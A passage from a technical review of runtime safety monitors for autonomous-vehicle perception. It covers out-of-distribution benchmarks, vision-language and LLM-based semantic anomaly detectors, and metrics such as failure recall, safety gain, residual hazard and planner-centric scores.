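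An alarm caused by a new city can still be useful for safety. In the example images from Fishyscapes, false anomalies in unfamiliar scenes often coincided with wrong labels from the segmentation network. The benchmark counts such alarms as errors, even though the network's output is unreliable there. However, these alarms are poor at locating hazards. If the detector flags half the road surface, the planner can't use the alarm to determine which part contains a crate.

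Ideally, a network would recognise familiar classes in new conditions and a detector would flag only unfamiliar objects. *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) evaluates both abilities together. For one of its test sets, an image generator inserted anomalies into 200 images that include night scenes and different kinds of weather. These images test the combination directly, but they bring back the problem of artificial objects.

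### Objects that training ignored

Street scenes contain many things that datasets don't assign to a useful class, such as benches, bins and parking meters. The network sees them during training, but the training loss ignores them. Nekrasov and colleagues found that current lidar methods are highly sensitive to these objects. The researchers labelled such objects as neither normal nor anomalous and left them out of the scores.

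That choice makes sense for measuring how well a detector finds truly new objects, but it hides false alarms. The detector isn't penalised for flagging a parking meter near the kerb, though a car that braked for every one would be unusable. The camera tests have similar exclusions. OoDIS leaves out regions such as bridges, advertising posts and the backs of signs, and RoadObstacle21 scores only the road area.

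Detection can also look too easy when the training data contains the supposedly unknown objects, even without labels. Gasperini (2023), in *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge*, points out that earlier methods learned about unknown objects from unlabelled regions of the training images, and so relied on examples of the things they were supposed to discover. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses the "other object" and "other structure" categories of a standard lidar dataset as unknowns in one of its tests. Unless the developer removes those objects from the training scans, such a test reveals little about how well the network detects objects it has never seen.

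### Small, staged test sets

All these benchmarks may be too small and artificial to represent the road. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 test images, and the STU test sequences come from six streets. Staged objects lie still on quiet roads, unlike a running deer or cargo falling from the vehicle ahead. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) credits STU with a better balance of coverage and realism because it includes both staged and natural anomalies, but only 2 of 70 sequences contain natural ones.

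Larger collections of naturally occurring debris are hard to obtain. Nekrasov and colleagues cite AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures showing that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, or about 60 million miles per such crash. Debris that causes no crash is more common, but the STU team still found only two usable cases in several hours of driving. Staging is also limited, because the team needed two spotters, a driver and someone to place the objects, drove no faster than 50 km/h, and cleared the road whenever another vehicle approached.

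Researchers can also search existing recordings for rare objects, as they did to build the CODA datasets. The scenes are natural, but many of the objects are traffic cones and barriers, which a network may have seen in training. Web photographs show stranger objects, but people tend to photograph and upload striking scenes more often than inconspicuous objects in poor light.

The objection applies much more strongly to good results than to bad ones. If a detector misses a third of the obstacles on a clear road, a larger test set is unlikely to show that it is ready for traffic. But Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark can't certify a system for use on the road. Even if a detector found the objects in all 51 STU test sequences, and the sequences were independent, we could only be 95% confident that it would miss objects in fewer than about 6% of similar sequences.

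## Vision-language and foundation models as anomaly detectors

A truck carrying traffic lights contains no unknown object, so a detector that looks for unknown objects has nothing to flag. Tesla drivers have met such trucks, and in one case the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha et al., 2023) calls this a semantic anomaly, in which familiar objects combine in a way that misleads the car. Another example is a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, which has made cars brake for no reason. The car's object detector is arguably right in both cases, since it did find traffic lights and a stop sign, so its uncertainty may stay low.

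Foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, might recognise unusual scenes. They provide general image features, and some can describe why a scene is odd. A monitor can use them to calculate a distance score, match parts of the image with words, or assess a description of the whole scene.

### Distance scores on pretrained features

Pretrained models learn from a much wider range of images than an ordinary classifier, so their features may separate things that such a classifier confuses, like the dogs and cats in the earlier experiment. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. The developer runs the frozen model on normal driving images and stores the feature vectors. On the road, the software finds the stored vector with the highest cosine similarity to the new image's vector. The lower this similarity, the higher the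 anomaly score.

On the hardware tested, the calculation is fast enough for a camera that delivers 30 images per second. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 48 to 57 images per second for two sizes of DINOv2 and 31 for a large CLIP model, at 2048 × 1024 pixels.

However, the features also react to harmless changes in appearance. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on semantic anomalies in CARLA, a driving simulator. When the stored images included normal views from the same routes, CLIP caught 86% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged 5% of normal images. When the stored images came only from other routes, it caught 99% but wrongly flagged 57% of normal images. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's features mixing what a scene looks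 like with what it means, so a new street can be flagged as an anomaly.

Pretrained features also have gaps. In tests that did not include driving data, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2 was better than CLIP at telling similar categories apart but did poorly on certain categories, possibly because its pretraining data contained few examples of them.

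### Matching objects with words

An open-vocabulary detector finds the objects named in a list that the developer can change at any time. One part of the network turns each word or phrase in the list into a vector, and another part turns each region of the image into a comparable vector. Each region gets the label whose vector is most similar to its own. Open-vocabulary segmentation does the same for pixels or outlined areas. To look for a new kind of object, the developer adds a phrase instead of collecting and labelling thousands of images.

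Someone still has to think of a phrase that describes the anomaly. If the list contains only "traffic light" and "truck", the detector will label the cargo as traffic lights and the vehicle as a truck, and neither label will seem unusual. Adding "traffic light on a truck" gives the cargo a better match. The list then also needs a contrasting phrase, such as "traffic light above a junction", or the detector may match ordinary lights to the new phrase. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore paired a long list of objects with descriptions such as "near the road" and "on the bridge".

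*Vision and Language* (2026) compared images with text prompts and found that one broad "hazard" prompt caused more false alarms than prompts for specific categories. The specific prompts worked best for hazards that change the whole scene, such as poor visibility, and were unreliable for small, local or flashing ones, such as emergency lights. A distant crate in the lane would probably also be hard to detect, because it is small and local.

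### A language model that assesses the scene

Elhafsi and colleagues passed the detector's output to a language model, which can relate the objects to each other. Their monitor did the following twice a second:

1. The open-vocabulary detector OWL-ViT turned the camera image into a list of objects and their surroundings.
2. The software inserted the list into a prompt with worked examples. For each object, the prompt asked whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
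3. The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answered the questions and classified the scene as normal or anomalous.

They tested it in CARLA on 50 anomalies: stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and strange objects such as an elephant beside the car's lane. They compared it with the Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, which estimates an object detector's epistemic uncertainty. The last two columns come from a separate test of whether each monitor flagged mistakes by the object detector.

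| Monitor | Anomalies detected | False alarms | Detector errors flagged | False alarms in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The language model was by far the best at detecting semantic anomalies but much worse than chance at catching detector errors, since random alarms in 42% of cases would catch about 42% of the errors. This is expected from the design, because the prompt describes the scene but doesn't include the output of the car's own detector. If that detector misses a pedestrian, OWL-ViT may still list one, but a pedestrian is a normal sight, so nothing in the prompt would lead the language model to raise an alarm.

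The scoring also accounts for part of the 92%. An anomaly counted as detected if the monitor flagged it at any point while it was in view, whereas the false alarm rate was calculated per half-second check. Independent random alarms on 22% of checks would catch 92% of anomalies that stay in view for five seconds. The Mahalanobis monitor had almost the same false alarm rate and caught only 48%, so the language model's result is probably not just luck. But on a road like the test scenes, the language model monitor would raise about 1,600 false alarms an hour, and at ordinary junctions with traffic lights it raised an alarm on 46% of checks.

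Most of the errors came from the scene description. With a perfect description taken from the simulator, the language model detected all 50 anomalies and its false alarm rate fell to 8%. OWL-ViT had sometimes hallucinated objects, for example labelling a real stop sign as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard when the scene had no billboard.

### AESOP's fast and slow stages

A language model that writes out its reasoning is too slow to check every image, so AESOP, a system by Sinha and colleagues, starts with a faster check. It turns the description of the scene into a vector and compares it with those of descriptions from earlier normal operation, using the distance score above. The system queries a large language model only if the description is unusual. The model then decides whether to continue or which fallback to use.

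The planner has to keep the fallbacks available while the language model generates its answer. Suppose a car could either pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane. Once the fast check raises an alarm, the planner may only take actions that leave both options open for K time steps, where K is the longest the answer may take. This usually makes the car slow down. If the model answers that the truck's traffic lights are harmless cargo, the car speeds up again.

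Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle will reach the chosen fallback area in a fixed time if the language model's answer arrives within K steps. The proof doesn't cover anomalies that the fast check misses or wrong choices by the language model. In a text-only test with an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

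In the CARLA tests, the fast check did better than the large models. With text vectors from Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter model, it caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms. GPT-4 caught 74% with 19% false alarms when it answered directly, and a version that received the image and reasoned step by step caught 89% with 10% false alarms. But the comparison favours Mistral because its figures assume a perfect list of the objects in view, whereas GPT-4 without images worked from OWL-ViT's list, which Elhafsi and colleagues had found to be the weak point.

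In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP reached the chosen fallback area every time, while a planner that ignored the language model's delay reached it 23% of the time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average when the team measured it over a network connection. The team also flew a real drone, but they didn't test the planner on a car, and a car on a motorway can't wait in place for an answer as a hovering drone can.

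### Preparing the answers in advance

FORTRESS, a successor to AESOP, runs its slow model queries during normal operation, before an alarm occurs (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*). A large model lists about ten general dangers in the current surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature", and a vision-language model marks possible places to stop or land. These queries take between 4 and 16 seconds. When an alarm occurs, the software only has to measure how close each nearby scene description is to the listed dangers, which takes 11 milliseconds, and plan a path around them, which takes 1.3 seconds on the drone's computer.

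The tests on driving used written scene descriptions only. The table shows how well each method separated dangerous descriptions from safe ones.

| Method | Dangerous descriptions flagged | Safe descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with OpenAI text vectors | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 100% | 77% |
| o4-mini, prompted directly | 88% | 15% |

GPT-4o caught every danger but also flagged most safe scenes as dangerous. The advantage over o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, was much smaller. The best source of text vectors depended on the task. OpenAI's were best for road vehicles, but on data from a walking robot they caught only 51% of dangers with 18% false alarms, while vectors from another model, Qwen2, caught 82% with 2%. A developer would need labelled examples of dangers from the car's own surroundings to choose between them.

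FORTRESS also needs another monitor to raise the alarm. It can improve what the vehicle does next, but it doesn't help if no monitor detects the anomaly.

### Newer tests on driving scenes

Tests published in 2025 and 2026 use newer models and more varied scenes. Their results are hard to compare because each test uses a different definition of an anomaly.

| Test | Material | Anomalies detected | Normal cases flagged |
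|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues | Real images of rare road scenes | 91% | about 3% |
| Runwal and colleagues | Practice videos for the British driving test | 77% | 47% |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Artificially generated videos | 77% | 12% |

In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) prompt a vision-language model to describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather in separate steps. The model then uses the image and all four descriptions to decide whether the scene is anomalous. This raised recall by about 18.5 percentage points over simpler prompts. They used the method to label images from the CODA collection, had people correct about half of the labels, and trained a smaller model to make the same decision in one step. The smaller model's accuracy was 93.8%.

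Even a 3% false-alarm rate is high when anomalies are rare. If one image in 10,000 shows a real anomaly, this model would raise roughly 300 false alarms for each correct one.

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a vision-language model that Nvidia tuned for robotics. The model received five frames from each five-second window and answered with one word. It flagged 51 of the 66 windows with a hazard and 84 of the 180 without one, so 38% of its alarms were correct. In a separate test of detecting road damage in still images, 82.8% of alarms were correct, and the paper bases its claim to have met its 80% goal on this result. However, 79% of those images showed damage, so random alarms would have been correct almost as often.

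In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) check what the car did as well as what was in the scene. A vision-language model receives a clip that ends before the outcome and predicts whether the driver should continue, slow down, stop or wait. It then compares the prediction with the car's actual motion. Stopping for traffic lights carried as cargo is classed as an anomaly, while driving on is classed as normal.

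In a variant of the test with nearly the same overall score, the method caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are the more dangerous errors. All the videos were generated, so the results don't show how well the method would work on real footage. The comparison also requires the car's motion, so a monitor that works this way can only raise an alarm once the car has begun to do the wrong thing.

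### Sensitivity to prompts and models

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a language model's answer. Elhafsi and colleagues describe one scene in which the model flagged a harmless building and another in which it accepted a stop sign on a billboard. Listing the objects in a different order reversed both answers. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), four language models given the same real scene reported 5%, 6%, 10% and 90% confidence that it was anomalous. The shortest prompt Runwal and colleagues tried produced only answers in a format the software couldn't read.

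A developer can make tests repeatable by fixing the prompt and making the model's output deterministic, but the order of objects in a real scene will still vary. Choosing the prompt can also inflate results. Adejumo and colleagues chose one part of their prompt from more than 30 wordings, using the same 235 clips on which they report their results, and they acknowledge that the gains need confirmation on new scenarios.

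### Seen before, or unfamiliar to whom?

A model trained on much of the web may have seen the test cases. The traffic lights on the truck and the stop sign on the billboard were widely shared online, and CODA has been public since 2022. Adejumo and colleagues show how much familiarity can matter. A model they trained was right in 94% of cases when its training data included other versions of the test scenarios, but in 74% when they kept whole groups of scenarios out of the training data.

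Training on similar cases helps a model detect hazards on the road. It is a problem only when a developer uses the test score to predict performance on hazards that nobody has photographed yet. Recordings made after the model's training ended would give a fairer estimate.

The wide training data also make it unclear what "out-of-distribution" means, since elephants, boats and trucks carrying traffic lights may all lie inside the distribution of a model trained on web images. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each scene with the vehicle's own records of normal operation. An elephant is then unusual because it doesn't appear in the fleet's records, regardless of what was in the foundation model's training data. Hodge and colleagues similarly tie safety claims to the operational design domain, which the developer defines without reference to any model's training data. However,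 the records of normal operation have to be complete, or the monitor will flag every new street, as CLIP did.

### Computing time in the car

The table compares average or median times from the studies above, with the distance a car covers in that time at 50 km/h.

| Step | Hardware | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP, object list and small text model | On-board robot computer | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
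| Runwal and colleagues, one-word answer | Desktop graphics card | 0.49 s | 7 m |
| AESOP, GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning | Cloud | 3.1 s | 43 m |
| AESOP, GPT-4 with reasoning | Cloud | 18.9 s | 262 m |
| Adejumo and colleagues, full check | Data centre processor | 46.9 s | 651 m |

Only the small text model is clearly fast enough for emergency braking, but it detected just 69% of anomalies in the CARLA test, the lowest rate among the text models. Runwal and colleagues argue that a delay of half a second is acceptable because semantic anomalies develop over seconds. This is plausible for a truck seen from far away, but their windows started two seconds apart, so up to two seconds could pass before the model received a frame of a new hazard. They also propose requiring several alarms in a row before the car reacts, which would add further delay.

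Faster hardware and smaller models will shorten these times, but shrinking a model can damage it in ways that are easy to miss. Runwal and colleagues stored their model's weights in a four-bit format called NF4. This version did slightly better than an eight-bit one on still images, but on video it caught only 7 of 66 hazards, while the eight-bit version caught 50. It still had the highest overall accuracy of the three versions tested on video, because most windows were normal and it rarely raised an alarm.

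### A monitor larger than the network it monitors

A language model with billions of parameters is even harder to analyse than a perception network. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that their language model's explanations often copied the worked examples in the prompt instead of analysing the scene. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model based its verdict on the right features of the image.

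One safeguard is to let the model only make the car more cautious. A wrong answer then makes the ride less comfortable and may cause a needless stop, though sudden braking has its own risks. In AESOP, the language model can also dismiss an alarm from the fast check. This makes the fast check's false alarms tolerable, but a wrong answer can cancel a correct warning. Whether such a monitor fails independently of the perception network needs to be tested separately.

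Another option is to use the large model outside the car. Brusnicki and colleagues labelled 9,640 images with a method that needs five queries per image, which is far too slow for driving but acceptable offline. Engineers can search fleet recordings the same way for trucks carrying traffic lights and add what they find to the training and test data, turning unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones. A false alarm then takes a reviewer a few seconds to dismiss instead of making a car brake. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the large model's answers, can bring some of the benefit into the car. However, the smaller model of Brusnicki and colleagues still has seven billion parameters, as many as the model that took half a second on a desktop graphics card. The smaller model was also trained on any mistakes that the human reviewers overlooked.

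## Measuring a monitor by the failures it catches

A high AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones does not show that a monitor makes a car safer. Such a score counts an alarm as correct if the input was unusual, but a safety argument depends on whether perception was wrong. Each frame falls into one of four groups:

| | Perception good enough | Perception failure |
|---|---|---|
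| **Alarm** | False alarm | Caught failure |
| **No alarm** | Correct silence | Missed failure |

Failure recall uses only the right-hand column:

failure recall = caught failures ÷ (caught failures + missed failures)

The false alarm rate is the corresponding share for the left-hand column, false alarms divided by all frames with good perception.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network produces 1,000 perception failures, 300 on OOD inputs and 700 on familiar ones. An OOD detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of familiar ones. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99, which is excellent. But it catches only 285 failures on OOD inputs and 35 on familiar ones, for a failure recall of 32%. Even if it flagged every OOD input, its recall would rise only to 33.5%.

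The example assumes that the detector flags familiar inputs equally often whether the network is right or wrong. It may flag failures more often, because difficult images can also look slightly unusual. If it flagged 20% of the failures on familiar inputs, its recall would be 42.5%. The developer can only measure the actual rate by testing the detector on labelled failures.

### Rare failures among many frames

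Failure recall alone isn't enough either, because a monitor that always raises an alarm has a recall of 100%. Suppose a camera delivers 10 frames a second and the monitor has a false alarm rate of 5% (again, all the numbers are invented). It wrongly flags about 1,800 of the 36,000 frames in an hour. If one frame in 100,000 is a hazardous failure and the monitor flags 95% of those, then 100,000 frames yield an average of 0.95 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. About one flagged frame in 5,300 is a hazardous failure. For half of the flagged frames to be hazardous failures, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or about one wrongly flagged frame every three hours.

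AUROC hardly reflects a monitor's performance at false alarm rates below 0.1%. It averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%, so this range contributes at most 0.001 to the total. A detector that catches every failure in this range and one that catches none could have AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.999.

Filtering over time can reduce false alarms. If the monitor must flag three frames in a row before the car reacts, and its errors are independent from frame to frame, the chance of a false alarm at any given frame falls from 5% to 0.0125%, or about 4.5 false alarms an hour. The chance of flagging three given failure frames in a row is 86%, and waiting for the third frame takes 0.2 seconds that the car may need for braking.

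Errors on consecutive frames are rarely independent, however. An odd shopfront or a patch of wet road stays in view for seconds. If false alarms come in runs of 20 frames, the 1,800 flagged frames an hour form 90 separate episodes, and a three-frame filter removes none of them. If hazardous failures also come in runs, each lasting 10 frames, one occurs about every 28 hours, and the monitor raises roughly 2,500 false episodes in that time. Counting episodes therefore gives a lower ratio of false alarms to failures than counting frames, but it is still far too high for automatic braking.

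Correlation between frames also affects recall. If a monitor misses a failure involving a person in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. It can therefore miss all of a ten-frame failure even if it flags 95% of failure frames overall, whereas with independent errors it would almost certainly flag at least one of the ten. A developer should therefore report recall per failure episode as well as per frame.

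### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should evaluate monitors on the inputs where the model errs. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs for which the model's output is correct. A perfect monitor accepts every input in that scope and rejects all others, whether or not they resemble the training data. The paper calls this task out-of-model-scope detection. Existing out-of-distribution scores, such as the Mahalanobis and energy scores, can also be used for this task, but an alarm counts as correct only when the model's output is wrong.

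They argue in part that "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no clear boundary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It isn't obvious at which step the images become OOD. If they are OOD from the first step, a perfect OOD detector rejects four correct outputs for every wrong one at that step.

One way to define the boundary is by performance, so that a set of images is OOD if the model does too badly on it. Henriksson and colleagues took a similar approach when they tested three segmentation networks on driving datasets. They counted a dataset as in-distribution if some rejection threshold met both of their example limits, on risk and on rejected pixels. Under that definition, the label depends on the network as well as the images. All three networks trained on the same data, but the images from Karlsruhe are in-distribution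 for two of them and OOD for the small DeepLab network.

Guérin and colleagues also used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD image and accepts every normal one. They tested it on 27 OOD datasets combined with two network designs. When the OOD images showed new classes, the detector's median failure recall was below 93%, because the networks also made mistakes on normal images, which the detector accepted. Its recall was even lower for images with changed brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool the network.

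A recall near 93% depends on the large share of OOD images in such tests. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of normal images and on every image of a new class. If normal and new-class images are equally common, a perfect OOD detector catches 100 of every 105 failures, or 95%. If only one image in 100 shows a new class, it catches 17% of failures. The second mix is probably more realistic, since most frames on the road are familiar.

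The choice of target also changed the ranking of six real monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, stores the range of feature values seen in training and rejects anything outside it. It clearly had the highest recall on model errors, but not on OOD images. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore miss the one that catches the most model errors.

The new target also suggests a small improvement to how monitors are trained. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including the few that the network gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues left out the images the network got wrong, the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

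*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, also counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives the term "out of model scope" another meaning, applying it to inputs for which the network's internal representation lacks the features its output normally relies on. Their absence might be a good warning sign, but a network can have those features and still be wrong, so detecting this isn't the same as detecting failures.

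### How simple confidence scores compare

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared how well methods from several research fields detect a classifier's errors. The images included wildlife camera photographs, tissue samples and the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Some tests used ordinary images, while others used images with added noise or blur, images of new subtypes of known classes, or images of entirely new classes.

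Their main measure combines the classifier's accuracy with the quality of the confidence score. The software rejects the least confident images step by step, calculates the error rate among the remaining images at each step, and averages these error rates. A lower average is better. The table shows results for two confidence scores on a vision transformer, a type of large image network.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
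|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and similar damage | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| New subtypes of known classes (BREEDS) | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10 mixed with new classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 20.8% | 18.5% |

The Mahalanobis distance was better only on the new classes, the kind of test its developers recommend it for. No method from the literature consistently beat the softmax baselines across all the datasets. These baselines included softmax confidence averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs.

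Jaeger and colleagues use their combined measure because AUROC can mislead even when it measures how well a monitor separates errors from correct outputs. A method that changes the network also changes which errors there are to detect, so its AUROC can rise if it makes the network worse and adds many obvious errors. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC for errors than dropout, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and left fewer undetected errors overall.

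The same study found that rounding can also weaken a monitor. A very confident network produces probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, and those images can no longer be ranked by confidence. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.95 with 64-bit numbers to 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers. Chips in cars often calculate at low precision to save power, so a monitor that worked in the laboratory could perform much worse in a car. Temperature scaling reduces the problem.

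This is strong evidence that a new monitor should have to beat softmax confidence, but it doesn't show that softmax confidence is a good monitor for a car. The tests used classifiers, which give an answer for every image, but a detector produces no confidence score for a person it misses.

Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, proposes using the trade-off between errors and rejected outputs as a link to safety requirements. Henriksson also points out that neither ISO 21448 nor the then unfinished ISO/PAS 8800 explains how to evaluate safety measures such as outlier detection.

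### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Counting errors still treats every error alike and ignores what the car does after an alarm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore compare the whole system with and without the monitor. They use one score for safety and another for how well the vehicle carries out its mission:

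- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor
- availability cost = mission performance without the monitor − mission performance with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored network. In the simplest case, each image is either right or wrong and every error is equally dangerous. Safety gain is then the share of all images that are caught failures, residual hazard the share that are missed failures, and availability cost the share that are false alarms. Failure recall follows directly:

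failure recall = safety gain ÷ (safety gain + residual hazard)

The team tried this in CARLA with a scenario much like the person behind the van. A pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and an emergency brake relies on a network to detect the pedestrian. The monitor checks the image's contrast and looks for bounding boxes that appear implausibly from one frame to the next. If it finds a problem, the car stops. The team ran the scenario 53 times with smoke, sun flare, rain, noise and other disturbances, and evaluated the same runs in two ways.

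| What the test counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught 76% of the errors, counted by frame, and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the frames. But it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%. One false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, and each run had 220 frames, so a false-alarm rate of a few per cent was enough to stop it early in most runs. Some of the errors the monitor caught presumably made no difference to whether the car hit the pedestrian.

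The exact figures deserve little weight. About 15% of 53 runs is eight accidents, so the monitor prevented about four. The simulated car stopped instantly, which favours the monitor. It also never resumed driving after a false alarm, which makes the loss of availability look worse than it would be for a car that can. The gap between the two rows is still large enough to show that frame-level results can't replace a test of the vehicle.

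False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In another experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone, and a monitor could reject zones that looked unsafe. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when counted by zone, but only 34% when Guerin and colleagues compared the places where the drone would actually land. The reduction was smaller because rejecting a good zone sometimes left only worse options. Needless hard braking would similarly reduce safety on the road if a lorry were close behind.

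The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) also recommends evaluating the whole system, for example by replaying the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the three measures to evaluate a monitor built from fuzzy rules, which work with degrees of truth instead of only true or false.

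### Three kinds of monitor on a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the same measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They combined three monitors:

- The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the limits of a normal approach.
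- The OOD monitor checks the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image against the range seen in training.
- The model-scope monitor checks whether the network's internal features lie within the range that they had for correct detections.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the network had seen in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, where a box counts as wrong if its IoU with the true runway is below 0.7. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the published figures.

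| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Failure recall | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 21% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 41% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the failures, but they also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use. They also conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined safety gain is almost the sum of their individual gains.

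The second conclusion is weaker than it seems. A monitor that rejected 20% of the images at random would also catch about 20% of the failures, so the ODD and OOD monitors did hardly better than chance. Combining three independent random monitors would also give nearly additive gains. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly more likely to reject images on which the network was wrong, and even it missed four failures in five. The ODD monitor has another justification, since the developer makes no safety claim outside the ODD, even if the network works there.

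The results changed when the researchers damaged the images. Under the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of them. The OOD monitor caught every failure because it rejected every image. The model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the failures, presumably because the noise had disturbed the internal features it relies on.

The OOD monitor reacted to damage in the images rather than to the network's errors. In the thickest fog, it rejected 95% of the images, although the network's error rate was only 29%, compared with 20% in clear conditions. Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable because such conditions are rare. That may be reasonable for an aircraft that can divert to another airport, but a car that stopped driving whenever there was fog would need a safe place to pull over each time.

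### Weighting failures by hazard

A missed pedestrian in the car's lane matters more than one walking away on the pavement. To reflect this, an engineer can give each failure a weight:

weighted failure recall = total weight of caught failures ÷ total weight of all failures

Suppose a monitor catches eight missed detections on the pavement, each with a weight of 0.1, but fails to catch two in the lane, each with a weight of 1 (invented numbers). Its ordinary failure recall is 80%, but its weighted recall is 0.8 ÷ 2.8, or 29%.

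Distance and sideways offset from the car's path provide a simple weight. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes this as a heuristic, since an error close in front is more likely to be critical, but notes that the actual danger depends on the driving function. A more specific approach is to check whether the person and the car are on a collision course and how hard the car would have to brake:

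required deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × distance)

Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 50 km/h must brake at 4.8 m/s² to stop for a person standing in the lane 20 metres ahead, and at 1.6 m/s² for a person 60 metres ahead. It doesn't need to brake for someone whose path never crosses its own. Weights based on required braking are easy to explain to an assessor, but calculating them requires predicting where the person will go.

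Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a learned planner determine the weights. They trained it on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes to predict where a car will be over roughly the next four seconds, given the map and the surrounding objects. To score a detector, they run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then compare the two predictions:

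PKL = sum over future times of D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = sum over positions of P × log(P ÷ Q)

P is the probability of each position given the true objects, and Q is the probability given the detected ones. Perfect detection gives a score of zero. Suppose there are only two positions, stopped before the crossing or beyond it. With the true objects, the planner stops with probability 0.9. If missing a pedestrian lowers that to 0.1, the score is 1.76. If missing someone on the far pavement lowers it only to 0.88, the score is 0.002.

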